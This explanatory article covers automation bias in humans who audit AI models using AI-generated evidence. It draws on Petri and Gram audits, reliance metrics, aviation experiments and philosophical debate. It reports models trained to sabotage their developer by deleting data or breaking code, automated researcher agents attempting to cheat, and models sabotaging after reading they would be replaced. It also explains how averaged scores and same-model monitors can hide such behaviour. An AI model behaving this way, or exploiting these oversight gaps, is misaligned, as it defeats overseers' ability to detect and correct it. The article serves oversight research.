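# Automation bias in people who oversee AI using AI-generated evidence

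## Automation bias and AI-produced evidence about AI

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with an automated system to favour its output and give too little weight to information that contradicts it. Researchers first studied it in aircraft cockpits, and later in hospitals and other workplaces. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of high-risk AI systems to help human overseers stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names.

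To find out whether a new AI model deceives its users or sabotages its work, developers have to observe it in a great many situations. People cannot read that much output, so developers delegate much of the work to AI models. The *overseer* is the person who must judge the *target model*, and the *assistant* is the AI that supplies the overseer with hypotheses, test cases, evidence, verdicts or reports. The assistant and the target are sometimes the same model.

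### One audit in five steps

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of the audits that the AI company Anthropic runs before it releases a model. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two benign versions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the output of Petri, an automated auditing tool.

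An audit begins with a hypothesis. The one in this case, that the model may be trying to sabotage Anthropic, was supplied in advance, but normally someone has to think of it. When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, its workflow diagram left forming hypotheses and designing scenarios to people. AI assistants have since begun to propose hypotheses too. The overseer still has to decide whether the list of hypotheses is good, and the hard part is noticing what is missing.

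The test cases come next. These are the inputs or scenarios that show how the target behaves. In Petri, a test case starts as a seed instruction, a plain-language description of what to investigate, and this audit used about 700 of them. An "auditor" model turns each seed into a scene. *Petri Concepts*, part of the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops the tool, illustrates this with a seed about a manic episode. The auditor writes a bland system message (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), then plays a user who has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada. The target sees the scene but never the seed. The overseer has to judge whether the scene really tests what the seed describes. An overseer in a hurry can avoid writing seeds, since Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more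 than 170.

Running the test cases needs almost no human attention. The auditor and the target exchange messages over many turns, while the auditor invents the results of the target's tool calls and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Bowman's audit produced about 2,100 transcripts this way. Someone doing the same by hand would have to construct every environment, including its emails and documents. Anthropic says that testing a hypothesis with Petri takes minutes of hands-on work.

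A "judge" model then scores every transcript on several dimensions, which in this audit included misaligned behaviour, unprompted sabotage of Anthropic and unprompted bizarre behaviour. The overseer can open any transcript and disagree with its score, but two hours spread over 2,100 transcripts allows only about three and a half seconds for each. In practice, the overseer reads a small selection, chosen largely on the basis of the scores.

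To produce the final report, Petri averaged each model's scores and drafted a summary. For the most blatant saboteur, both were damning. For the other two saboteurs, the summary contained no accusation of sabotage, and the averages looked much like those of the benign models. Yet the scores and notes on individual transcripts had almost always recorded the sabotage correctly. Aggregation obscured this evidence, probably because all five models misbehaved in diffuse and erratic ways. Bowman recovered it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and identified all five models correctly.

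The assistant alone exposed one of the three saboteurs, while the assistant and a careful reader together exposed all three. The difference is striking, but it rests on five models and one auditor, an expert who knew that the set might include saboteurs. Nobody audited the same models without Petri or tried the experiment with a reader who had less reason to be suspicious.

### What can go wrong, and what to call it

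Bowman opened the transcripts. A colleague with a deadline might not have, and most of this field's terms describe what happens when people skip that step.

An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. If the colleague had read only the summary, two saboteurs would have passed the audit. A *commission error* is accepting or acting on wrong automated advice. In one transcript, a benign model acting as a monitor gave a clearly false and misleading report. If the summary had presented this lapse as sabotage, a colleague who signed it would have wrongly labeled a benign model a saboteur. Bowman looked for further clear examples, could not substantiate any, and put the probability of sabotage below one half.

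*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. It is harder to prove than it sounds because it depends on how reliable the system is. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models do, the scores alone would have identified every saboteur. A quick look at the averages would then have been reasonable, but with five erratic models it meant missing two saboteurs.

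*Anchoring* means staying too close to the first suggestion or value one sees. Suppose the judge model scores a transcript 0.2 for sabotage on a 0-to-1 scale. The colleague reads the transcript, thinks the score is too low and settles on 0.3, but someone who hadn't seen the score would have said 0.7. The colleague is still badly wrong despite checking the assistant's work and disagreeing with it. *Confirmation bias* is seeking or interpreting evidence so that it supports what one already believes. All five models behaved erratically, which left plenty of room for this bias. Someone who suspected a benign model could have found odd transcripts to support the suspicion, or explained away a deleted file after deciding that a saboteur was merely clumsy.

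Automation bias is clearest when the contrary evidence is in full view. A colleague who sees both a reassuring average and a transcript of sabotage, and goes with the average, has weighed the evidence badly. This is usually what distinguishes automation bias from complacency, which is checking too little. The two overlap, however, because people who think highly of a system's output also tend to check it less.

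Omission and commission errors are outcomes that an experimenter can count, and a tired or unskilled reader can make either without any bias. Anchoring and confirmation bias can occur without a machine, for example in response to a human colleague's first guess. They are relevant here because the first value an overseer sees in an AI-assisted audit often comes from the AI assistant.

AI-written reports also make it harder to separate omission errors from commission errors, which were fairly easy to tell apart with older equipment. When a warning light fails to come on, it gives the pilot no advice, so a pilot who misses the fault has made an omission error. When a written summary reports "no evidence of sabotage" although sabotage occurred, it fails to alert the overseer and also makes a misleading claim, so an overseer who accepts it has arguably made both errors.

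### Current use of AI auditors and researchers

Bowman's session was an exercise, but it used the settings of a production audit. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. The results are published as headline findings. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called the model "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". Anthropic reported a slight regression on the same audit for Claude Mythos 5.1. AI also helps to draft and review such documents. One Anthropic system card includes a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", and the company used Claude Opus 4.6 to help debug the code for that model's own evaluations.

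People mainly check transcripts, and mainly the ones that the judge model has ranked highest. Anthropic recommends combining the scores with careful reading. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They devised scenarios, ran them with Petri and read the transcripts themselves to find case studies. To estimate how often each behaviour occurred, they had GPT-5.5 sort 20 runs per target model into categories. They warn that their error bars account for the small number of runs but not for any mistakes by the judge. Other researchers have started to test the auditors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours that the models do not disclose when asked, and used it to study which tools help an AI auditor most.

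Anthropic's automated alignment researchers go beyond examining models to repairing them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, applies it to a small model and receives a score, repeating this for up to 48 hours. A search yields roughly 150 scored methods, far more than a person could rerun. The agent must therefore write a "mini-paper" before it sees any result, so that a person can understand what it tried and why. People read the mini-papers, and other AI models read the code. One monitor looks for forbidden shortcuts, and another rejects a method if the code differs materially from the description.

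How well this works depends on the monitors. Anthropic reports that a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor searched about 1,600 transcripts of these agents at work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. The monitor was the same model as the agents, and the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating it noticed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because this model's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but adds that future models may differ.

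The volume of AI-produced evidence can make it hard to evaluate, even when it comes with scores and documentation. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes experiments in which four to six Claude agents produced a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, in about 16 hours. The researchers tried metric scores, surveys of colleagues and detailed reading of transcripts, but still found it hard to judge how good a run had been.

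Google DeepMind's corresponding tool, Gram, builds on Petri and concentrates on sabotage by coding and research agents. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026), in *Gram*, ran Gemini models through 17 simulated scenarios and found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of the trajectories. Gram also includes an experimental investigator agent, which takes over the first step of the audit. It rebuilds a scene in which a model misbehaved, forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them by changing one element at a time. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about the project, describes a model summarising a budget spreadsheet that recommended the model's own replacement. The agent found that removing a sentence about "wiping model weights" reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. The researchers use findings like this to separate real misalignment from behaviour induced by the wording of the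 prompt. However, the hypothesis, the experiment and the explanation can all reach the overseer from a single assistant. To check them, a person has to ask whether the rebuilt scene is faithful and which rival explanations the agent never tried.

### Scalable oversight

Many researchers hope to turn this dependence on AI help into a strength. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check unaided. Someone who could never find the flaw in a large program may recognise it once an AI critic has pointed to the line. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. These methods assume that judging work is easier than doing it, and that good help makes judging easier still.

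These schemes depend on a human judge, and developers may train models on that judge's verdicts. If the judge simply adopts the assistant's view, the scheme adds no supervision, and training on those verdicts rewards models for being persuasive. Chen and colleagues chose their task with a related risk in mind. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on work that is hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement lets its errors through. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by working on failures that have public benchmarks, so they can measure whether a fix works. Scalable oversight is mostly about cases without such benchmarks, where a person has to decide.

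### The International AI Safety Report and the open questions

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss automation bias in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to guide. In studies of aviation and monitoring tasks, they write, users have both overlooked problems that the automated system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. The evidence on AI covers highly automated tasks and assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and evidence on generative AI has grown since the report's first edition in January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

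The experiment they discuss at most length had 2,784 participants, who did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. The finding about effort is a concern for auditors, because the extra effort of opening and reading transcripts exposed two of the three saboteurs in Bowman's session.

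The remedies Bengio and colleagues list are more accountability, procedures that make people think slowly before they accept advice, and "reliance drills" in which an organisation tests its staff for over-reliance. They say the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on context. They also note that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so a rule against delegating works against their incentives. They mention a concern, which they class as highly speculative, that weaker decision-making skills could one day impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors.

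These studies describe automation bias in aviation, monitoring, medicine, annotation and writing. They do not cover auditing an AI model, which differs from all of these settings because the assistant can supply the question as well as the answer. Overseers may make three kinds of error. They may over-trust the assistant and accept wrong verdicts that comparable people working without it would have rejected. They may anchor, so that even when they check, their judgement stays near the assistant's score or within its list of hypotheses. They may also stop searching once they have a plausible set of test cases or a finished answer. An overseer could avoid one of these errors and still make another, for example by catching every false verdict in a report but never thinking of a test that the assistant left out.

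## How over-reliance is measured and when deferring is right

An overseer's rate of agreement with an AI assistant doesn't show whether they are checking its answers. Someone who agrees nine times out of ten may be approving answers without checking them, or may be checking every answer and finding most of them correct. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same agreement rate is also compatible with very different levels of accuracy. Suppose an AI gives correct recommendations on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person follows seven of the ten. If the three overrides fall on the three wrong recommendations, all ten final decisions are right. If they fall on correct recommendations, only four are. Accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100% when agreement is 70%.

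A study of over-reliance needs cases where the experimenter knows that the assistant is wrong. It also needs an unassisted baseline, because people would make some of the same errors without the assistant. Suppose overseers accept 70 out of 100 wrong verdicts. If comparable people working alone also misjudge 70 of those cases, the assistant has done no net harm. If they misjudge only 40, the assistant has caused a net increase of 30 errors. Over-reliance is that difference, and Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured it this way in Google DeepMind's experiments with human raters. Audits usually lack the known answers that laboratory tasks have, so an organisation that wants to measure over-reliance in its own overseers may have to plant errors for them to find.

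Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for measuring how often they agree with its advice. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the two had a correlation of only 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement between participants.

### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure reports people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why this separation matters. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking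 the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that accuracy can rise merely because people follow more advice, if most of it is right.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a finer pair of measures. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's answer, then decide again. *Relative AI reliance* is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and both exclude cases where the first answer matched the AI's, since agreement there may only mean that the person knew the answer.

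Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. When the AI gave advice without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 71.87% and relative AI reliance was 29.59%, meaning that participants usually resisted bad advice but also rejected about 70% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance to 38.87%, with no significant change in self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people better at accepting correct advice than feature-based explanations did, but worse at resisting wrong advice than no explanation did.

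Schoeffer and colleagues note two problems with recording people's answers before showing them the AI's. People may anchor on their own initial guess, and in many real settings nobody makes one before seeing the AI's answer. For example, an overseer who opens transcripts in the order of a judge model's scores is exposed to the model's assessment before forming their own.

For numerical answers, researchers use *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by how far the advice was from the person's first answer. Suppose an overseer rates a transcript 0.7 for sabotage, sees that the judge model gave it 0.2, and settles on 0.3. The overseer has moved 0.4 towards a score that was 0.5 away, so the weight is 0.8. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The measure doesn't show whether the advice deserved its influence, since a weight of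 0.8 is too high for a bad judge model and may be too low for an excellent one.

Signal detection theory separates two quantities that all these measures tend to mix. *Sensitivity* is how well someone can distinguish a signal (here, an error by the assistant) from noise (a correct answer that looks odd). The *response threshold* is how much evidence that person wants before acting. Two overseers with equal sensitivity can behave very differently if one objects at the first oddity and the other waits for proof. Researchers calculate both quantities from the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers wrongly challenged, after converting each share into a position on a normal curve, written z. Sensitivity is z(caught) − z(wrongly challenged), and the threshold is minus the average of the two z values.

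An overseer's sensitivity depends partly on the evidence available. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, considers whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely as well as whether the overseer can notice them. Overseers who read only a summary will be less sensitive to sabotage if the summary averages away the evidence of it. Their threshold can also shift, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that figures for accuracy and agreement don't show when this has happened. The paper finds that assistance built around hypotheses leaves people's thresholds close to where they would be without AI.

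### A worked example

Consider a task with two possible answers, such as whether a transcript contains sabotage. The assistant is right with probability p. The reviewer overturns its right answers at rate f and catches its wrong ones at rate c. Because there are only two answers, overturning a wrong one always produces the right one. Final accuracy is therefore

accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Suppose an AI assistant gives the right verdict 90% of the time (p = 0.9), and a reviewer overturns 5% of its correct verdicts (f = 0.05) and corrects 30% of its wrong ones (c = 0.3). Out of 1,000 verdicts, the assistant gets 900 right, and the reviewer wrongly overturns 45 of them. It gets 100 wrong, and the reviewer corrects 30. That leaves 885 correct verdicts, or 88.5%, which is worse than the 90% the assistant would have achieved alone. The reviewer has overturned 75 verdicts, so agreement is 92.5%.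 With the same assistant and the same agreement, accuracy would have been 97.5% if all 75 overrides had been justified and 82.5% if all had been mistaken.

Review improves on the assistant only if the reviewer rescues more verdicts than they spoil, which requires (1 − p)c > pf. The break-even catch rate is

c = pf / (1 − p) = (0.9 × 0.05) / 0.1 = 0.45

This reviewer would have to catch 45% of the assistant's errors to avoid lowering accuracy. The required rate rises quickly as assistants improve. At p = 0.99 with the same 5% rate of mistaken overrides, the break-even catch rate is 4.95, which is impossible. Even a reviewer who caught every error would lower accuracy if they wrongly overturned more than about 1% of the assistant's correct answers.

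The reviewer has some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. A 30% catch rate and a 5% rate of false challenges correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.1, where 0 would mean guessing. If the evidence for right and wrong verdicts follows two bell curves of equal spread, this reviewer would be most accurate by agreeing with the assistant almost every time and overturning a verdict only on much stronger evidence than they now require. They would then overturn about 5 of the 900 right verdicts and catch about 8 of the 100 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 90.3%.

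### The case for deferring

There is a serious argument that much of what looks like automation bias is good sense. Suppose an assistant answers two-option questions correctly with probability p, and a reviewer who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones overturns a fraction f of both. Expected accuracy is then p − f(2p − 1), so if p is above one half, every additional override lowers it. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that a human reviewer with no ability to discern errors cannot be expected to beat the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an AI whose mistakes are random, with no pattern a person could learn. They argue that people should always follow such an AI when it is better than they are on average, and never when it is worse.

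Reviewers who have some ability to tell good advice from bad should still lean towards accepting a good assistant's advice. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person working with an alarm does best with a lenient threshold for believing in a threat when the alarm has sounded and a strict one when it hasn't. In a similar model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general inclination to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can damage them when the person is more accurate.

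Some experiments make deference look worse than it would be in practice. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier tests of scalable oversight in which the experimenters told a model to argue for the correct answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half. This gives both cases equal statistical power, but it means that anyone who always believes the model scores 50%. If the model argued for its own answer and was right 75% of the time, always believing it would score 75%. Recchia and colleagues conclude that an oversight method should have to outperform deference to the model, a test that many proposals have not faced.

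The largest reviews of the evidence give deference some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the human was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54).

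Two tasks from one set of experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' sample show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. On decisions, where people chose from fixed options, combinations did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). The average effect was positive for creating content (g = 0.19), but not distinguishable from zero. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

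These experiments mostly predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found much the same pattern, with people and AI together doing better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure uses only the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. This time explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, though the authors treat such associations as exploratory. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a "sanity check". The agreement with their earlier, manual analysis is reassuring, but results in both vary enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any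 particular task.

These losses don't measure automation bias, because on a two-answer task a team can do worse than the AI alone only if people overturn more of the AI's right answers than wrong ones. Where the AI was the stronger party, the losses suggest too little deference at least as much as too much.

People sometimes reject good advice from machines, a tendency known as *algorithm aversion*. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, note that research on automation bias rarely mentions this opposite tendency. They cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) for the finding that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may avoid it even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Trust can also recover for poor reasons. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), participants knew that an automated aid had made twice as many errors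 as they had, yet trusted it more after hearing why it might err.

### What the case for deferring assumes

The argument depends on how reliable the assistant is. The worked example assumed p was 0.9, but an auditor has no such number for a new target model. A score from earlier targets may not carry over, especially if the new one misbehaves in unfamiliar ways or is the same model as the assistant. For example, Petri's averages were a poor guide to the erratic models in Bowman's audit.

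It also assumes that errors have no pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people may learn to recognise systematic errors, in which case judging case by case can work better than any blanket rule. Systematic errors also make blanket deference more dangerous. An assistant could be right about 99% of transcripts and wrong about every transcript in which the target sabotages a backup. An overseer who always defers would miss every case of this sabotage, and running more test cases would only add false reassurance.

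The assumption that the goal is average accuracy fits auditing worst. If 5 transcripts in 1,000 contain sabotage, an assistant that clears all 1,000 is 99.5% accurate but misses every case of sabotage. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result from signal detection that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how sensitive the detector is, and how good or bad each outcome is relative to the others. If missing a fault is far worse than raising a false alarm, an overseer should challenge many verdicts that are probably correct.

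The table shows how much this matters for the reviewer from the worked example. It keeps the reviewer's sensitivity fixed and changes only the threshold, again assuming two bell curves of equal spread. The last column is a penalty score, with 1 point for each right verdict the reviewer overturns and 10 for each wrong one the reviewer misses.

| Policy | Right verdicts overturned, of 900 | Wrong verdicts caught, of 100 | Accuracy | Cost |
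|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 1,000 |
| Threshold with the highest accuracy | 5 | 8 | 90.3% | 925 |
| The reviewer as described | 45 | 30 | 88.5% | 745 |
| Threshold with the lowest cost | 288 | 74 | 68.6% | 548 |

The policy with the lowest cost is by far the least accurate, with a third of its verdicts wrong. If researchers scored these reviewers on accuracy, they would rank the most useful one last and might describe its 288 mistaken challenges as algorithm aversion. The high error rate is acceptable if a challenge leads to a second look, and if that look takes little effort compared with the harm of releasing a model that has a serious fault. Higher sensitivity would be better, since it would catch more faults at any given rate of false alarms.

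### The dispute over what is wrong with automation bias

Philosophers have begun to debate whether deferring to a machine is a fault and, if so, what kind. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without looking at contrary evidence they could easily have consulted, which is negligence and close to complacency. In the strong form, people follow the system even after seeing the contrary evidence.

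A sceptic can reply that the strong form, in which people abandon their own answer for the AI's, is often rational. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which pathologists abandoned their own estimate for the AI's in 67 of 560 cases. The pathologist had been right in 38 of those 67. But if the pathologists were unsure and the AI had a good record, switching may have been a sensible policy even though it sometimes went wrong.

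Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, regardless of the user's self-confidence. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, but an AI then labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the applicant has irregular gig-economy income and that the AI's training data underrepresents people with such income, but defers anyway because the AI is usually right. The example is more convincing than the general claim. A sound policy of deferring will produce some bad outcomes, so counting them cannot by itself prove bias. The loan officer is at fault for ignoring a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

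A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provides better evidence for the strong form. Among players who had judged that their partner was very likely to refuse to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect, so these players were responding to the label.

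The paper's main claim is moral. People who defer despite contrary evidence may be acting against their own considered judgement, which compromises their autonomy, although the authors concede that this argument doesn't cover someone who is undecided and sincerely trusts the system more. They also blame institutions, because staff who must write a long justification for every disagreement with the system, but none for agreement, may stop regarding themselves as entitled to decide. Finally, they argue that where lives or basic interests are at stake, a human decision-maker owes the people affected reasons specific to their case, which the system's general reliability doesn't provide. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) goes further, arguing that some decisions about life and liberty would be unjust if a machine made them, even if human experts agreed with the machine.

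Others are more willing to treat AI as an authority. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) respond to Boisseau (2026), who rejects the popular analogy between AI and human experts. They argue that the analogy only has to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, something whose output it can be reasonable to trust, even if AI is not an expert. Jovchevski and colleagues accept part of this. They say that deferring can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task that people cannot check, and that human intervention might then be undesirable.

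Auditing doesn't fit that exception well, because an audit is supposed to establish whether an AI deserves such trust. The duty to give reasons also matters in practice, because anyone who reads a safety report with a judge model's score and an overseer's signature will take them for two separate opinions. If the overseer signed because the judge model is usually right, the signature adds no evidence about the target.

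## What aviation and control-room experiments found

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment on whether an automated aid makes people miss things they would otherwise notice. Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The rest had only the map and gauges. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid was imperfect but the gauges were always right.

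*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had an automated aid with students who did not. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the gap between the groups should set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpit design.

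Overall, however, aided students did better than unaided students. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68, because the aid was right most of the time. But following the aid every time would have produced 88 correct responses. On average, the students responded correctly to about five and a half of the 12 events where the aid failed, but made errors on nearly as many of the events it had announced correctly.

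On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain these errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka's group then looked for remedies in an experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither kind of error changed significantly when students had a second crew member, when they were told that they must verify the aid's instructions, or when "Verify" appeared beside each instruction. Explaining omission and commission errors in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions.

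Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator of a "glass cockpit", where computer displays replace most of the dials. The pilots missed about 55% of the failures that the automation did not report. When they received a false message about an engine fire, they shut the engine down even though the other engine indicators were normal. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

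No pilots flew those scenarios without automation, so the 55% does not measure over-reliance. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) did include an unaided baseline in their experiment on how pilots deal with ice on the wings or tail. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that pilots with an aid made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid's information was accurate, and did worse when it was not. Inaccurate information did more harm when the aid recommended an action as well as diagnosing the problem.

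### When the computer proposes the route

The aids in these experiments mostly reported what was happening, but AI assistants in an audit may also propose what to try. The closest early parallel to that is a study of flight planning, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). Its participants were 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot thought aloud while deciding what the aircraft should do in four cases where bad weather lay across the planned route.

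Ten pilots had to sketch their own routes on a map, one leg at a time, while the computer calculated fuel, arrival time and altitude. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The remaining ten had both tools, and the computer also showed them a suggested route as soon as each case opened. The table shows how many pilots in each group explored more than one direction in detail, and how many chose the computer's suggestion or went the same way round the storm.

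| Case and behaviour | Sketched their own | Could request a route | Saw a route at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: explored more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2: explored more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 2: chose the computer's direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3: explored more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
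| 4: explored more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 4: chose the computer's direction | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the first case every pilot went north of the storm, but six of the ten who sketched their own routes stayed further from it than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues traced this to the decision about where to go after a particular navigation point. Pilots drawing their own routes had to zoom in to make that decision, and seeing how close the next leg ran to the forecast thunderstorms led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a complete route had the same weather data, but they mostly looked at the route on the national map and decided it was fine, without facing the decision that prompted the question. The researchers admit they made the same oversight when they designed the case.

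The computer helped in the second case. Strong winds made the northern route better, but four of the pilots sketching their own routes chose a southern route, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind display.

Layton and colleagues chose the third case because the computer handled it badly. Its route-finder treated forecasts as certain, so it sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. Nine of the ten pilots who saw this route at the start explored another direction in detail. Several of them worked out a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and returned to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One said in the debriefing that he preferred the western route.

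Layton and colleagues conclude that the design induced 40% of pilots to select a poor plan. That overstates the effect, since one of the ten pilots who received no suggestion chose the same route. The difference is three pilots, and groups of ten would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time even if the design had no effect. The pilots had also just seen two good suggestions, which may have made the third more persuasive. The first case is stronger evidence that a proposed route changes what people consider, although every route pilots chose in that case was acceptable.

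*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* and concluded that an early suggestion can influence how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the alternatives.

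Keeping people busy does not fully solve the problem. The pilot who chose the poor route unprompted had built it himself, picking the leg that looked safest at each step without comparing whole routes. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could display the best route in each direction, so that people would have to compare them. They warn that people might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one. The same risk applies when an AI proposes test cases.

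### Three ways a check can fail

Someone who accepts a wrong answer may not have looked at the contrary evidence, may have looked without taking it in, or may have understood it and discounted it. Final decisions don't show which happened, so Manzey and colleagues recorded what people checked. They trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Each reading was hidden until a student clicked on it, and then stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis.

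In the researchers' first experiment, 42 students diagnosed faults with an automated aid and 14 did so without one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got the next one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. This is a large effect measured against a proper baseline, and it occurred even though the researchers had explicitly warned the students to check the aid's diagnoses.

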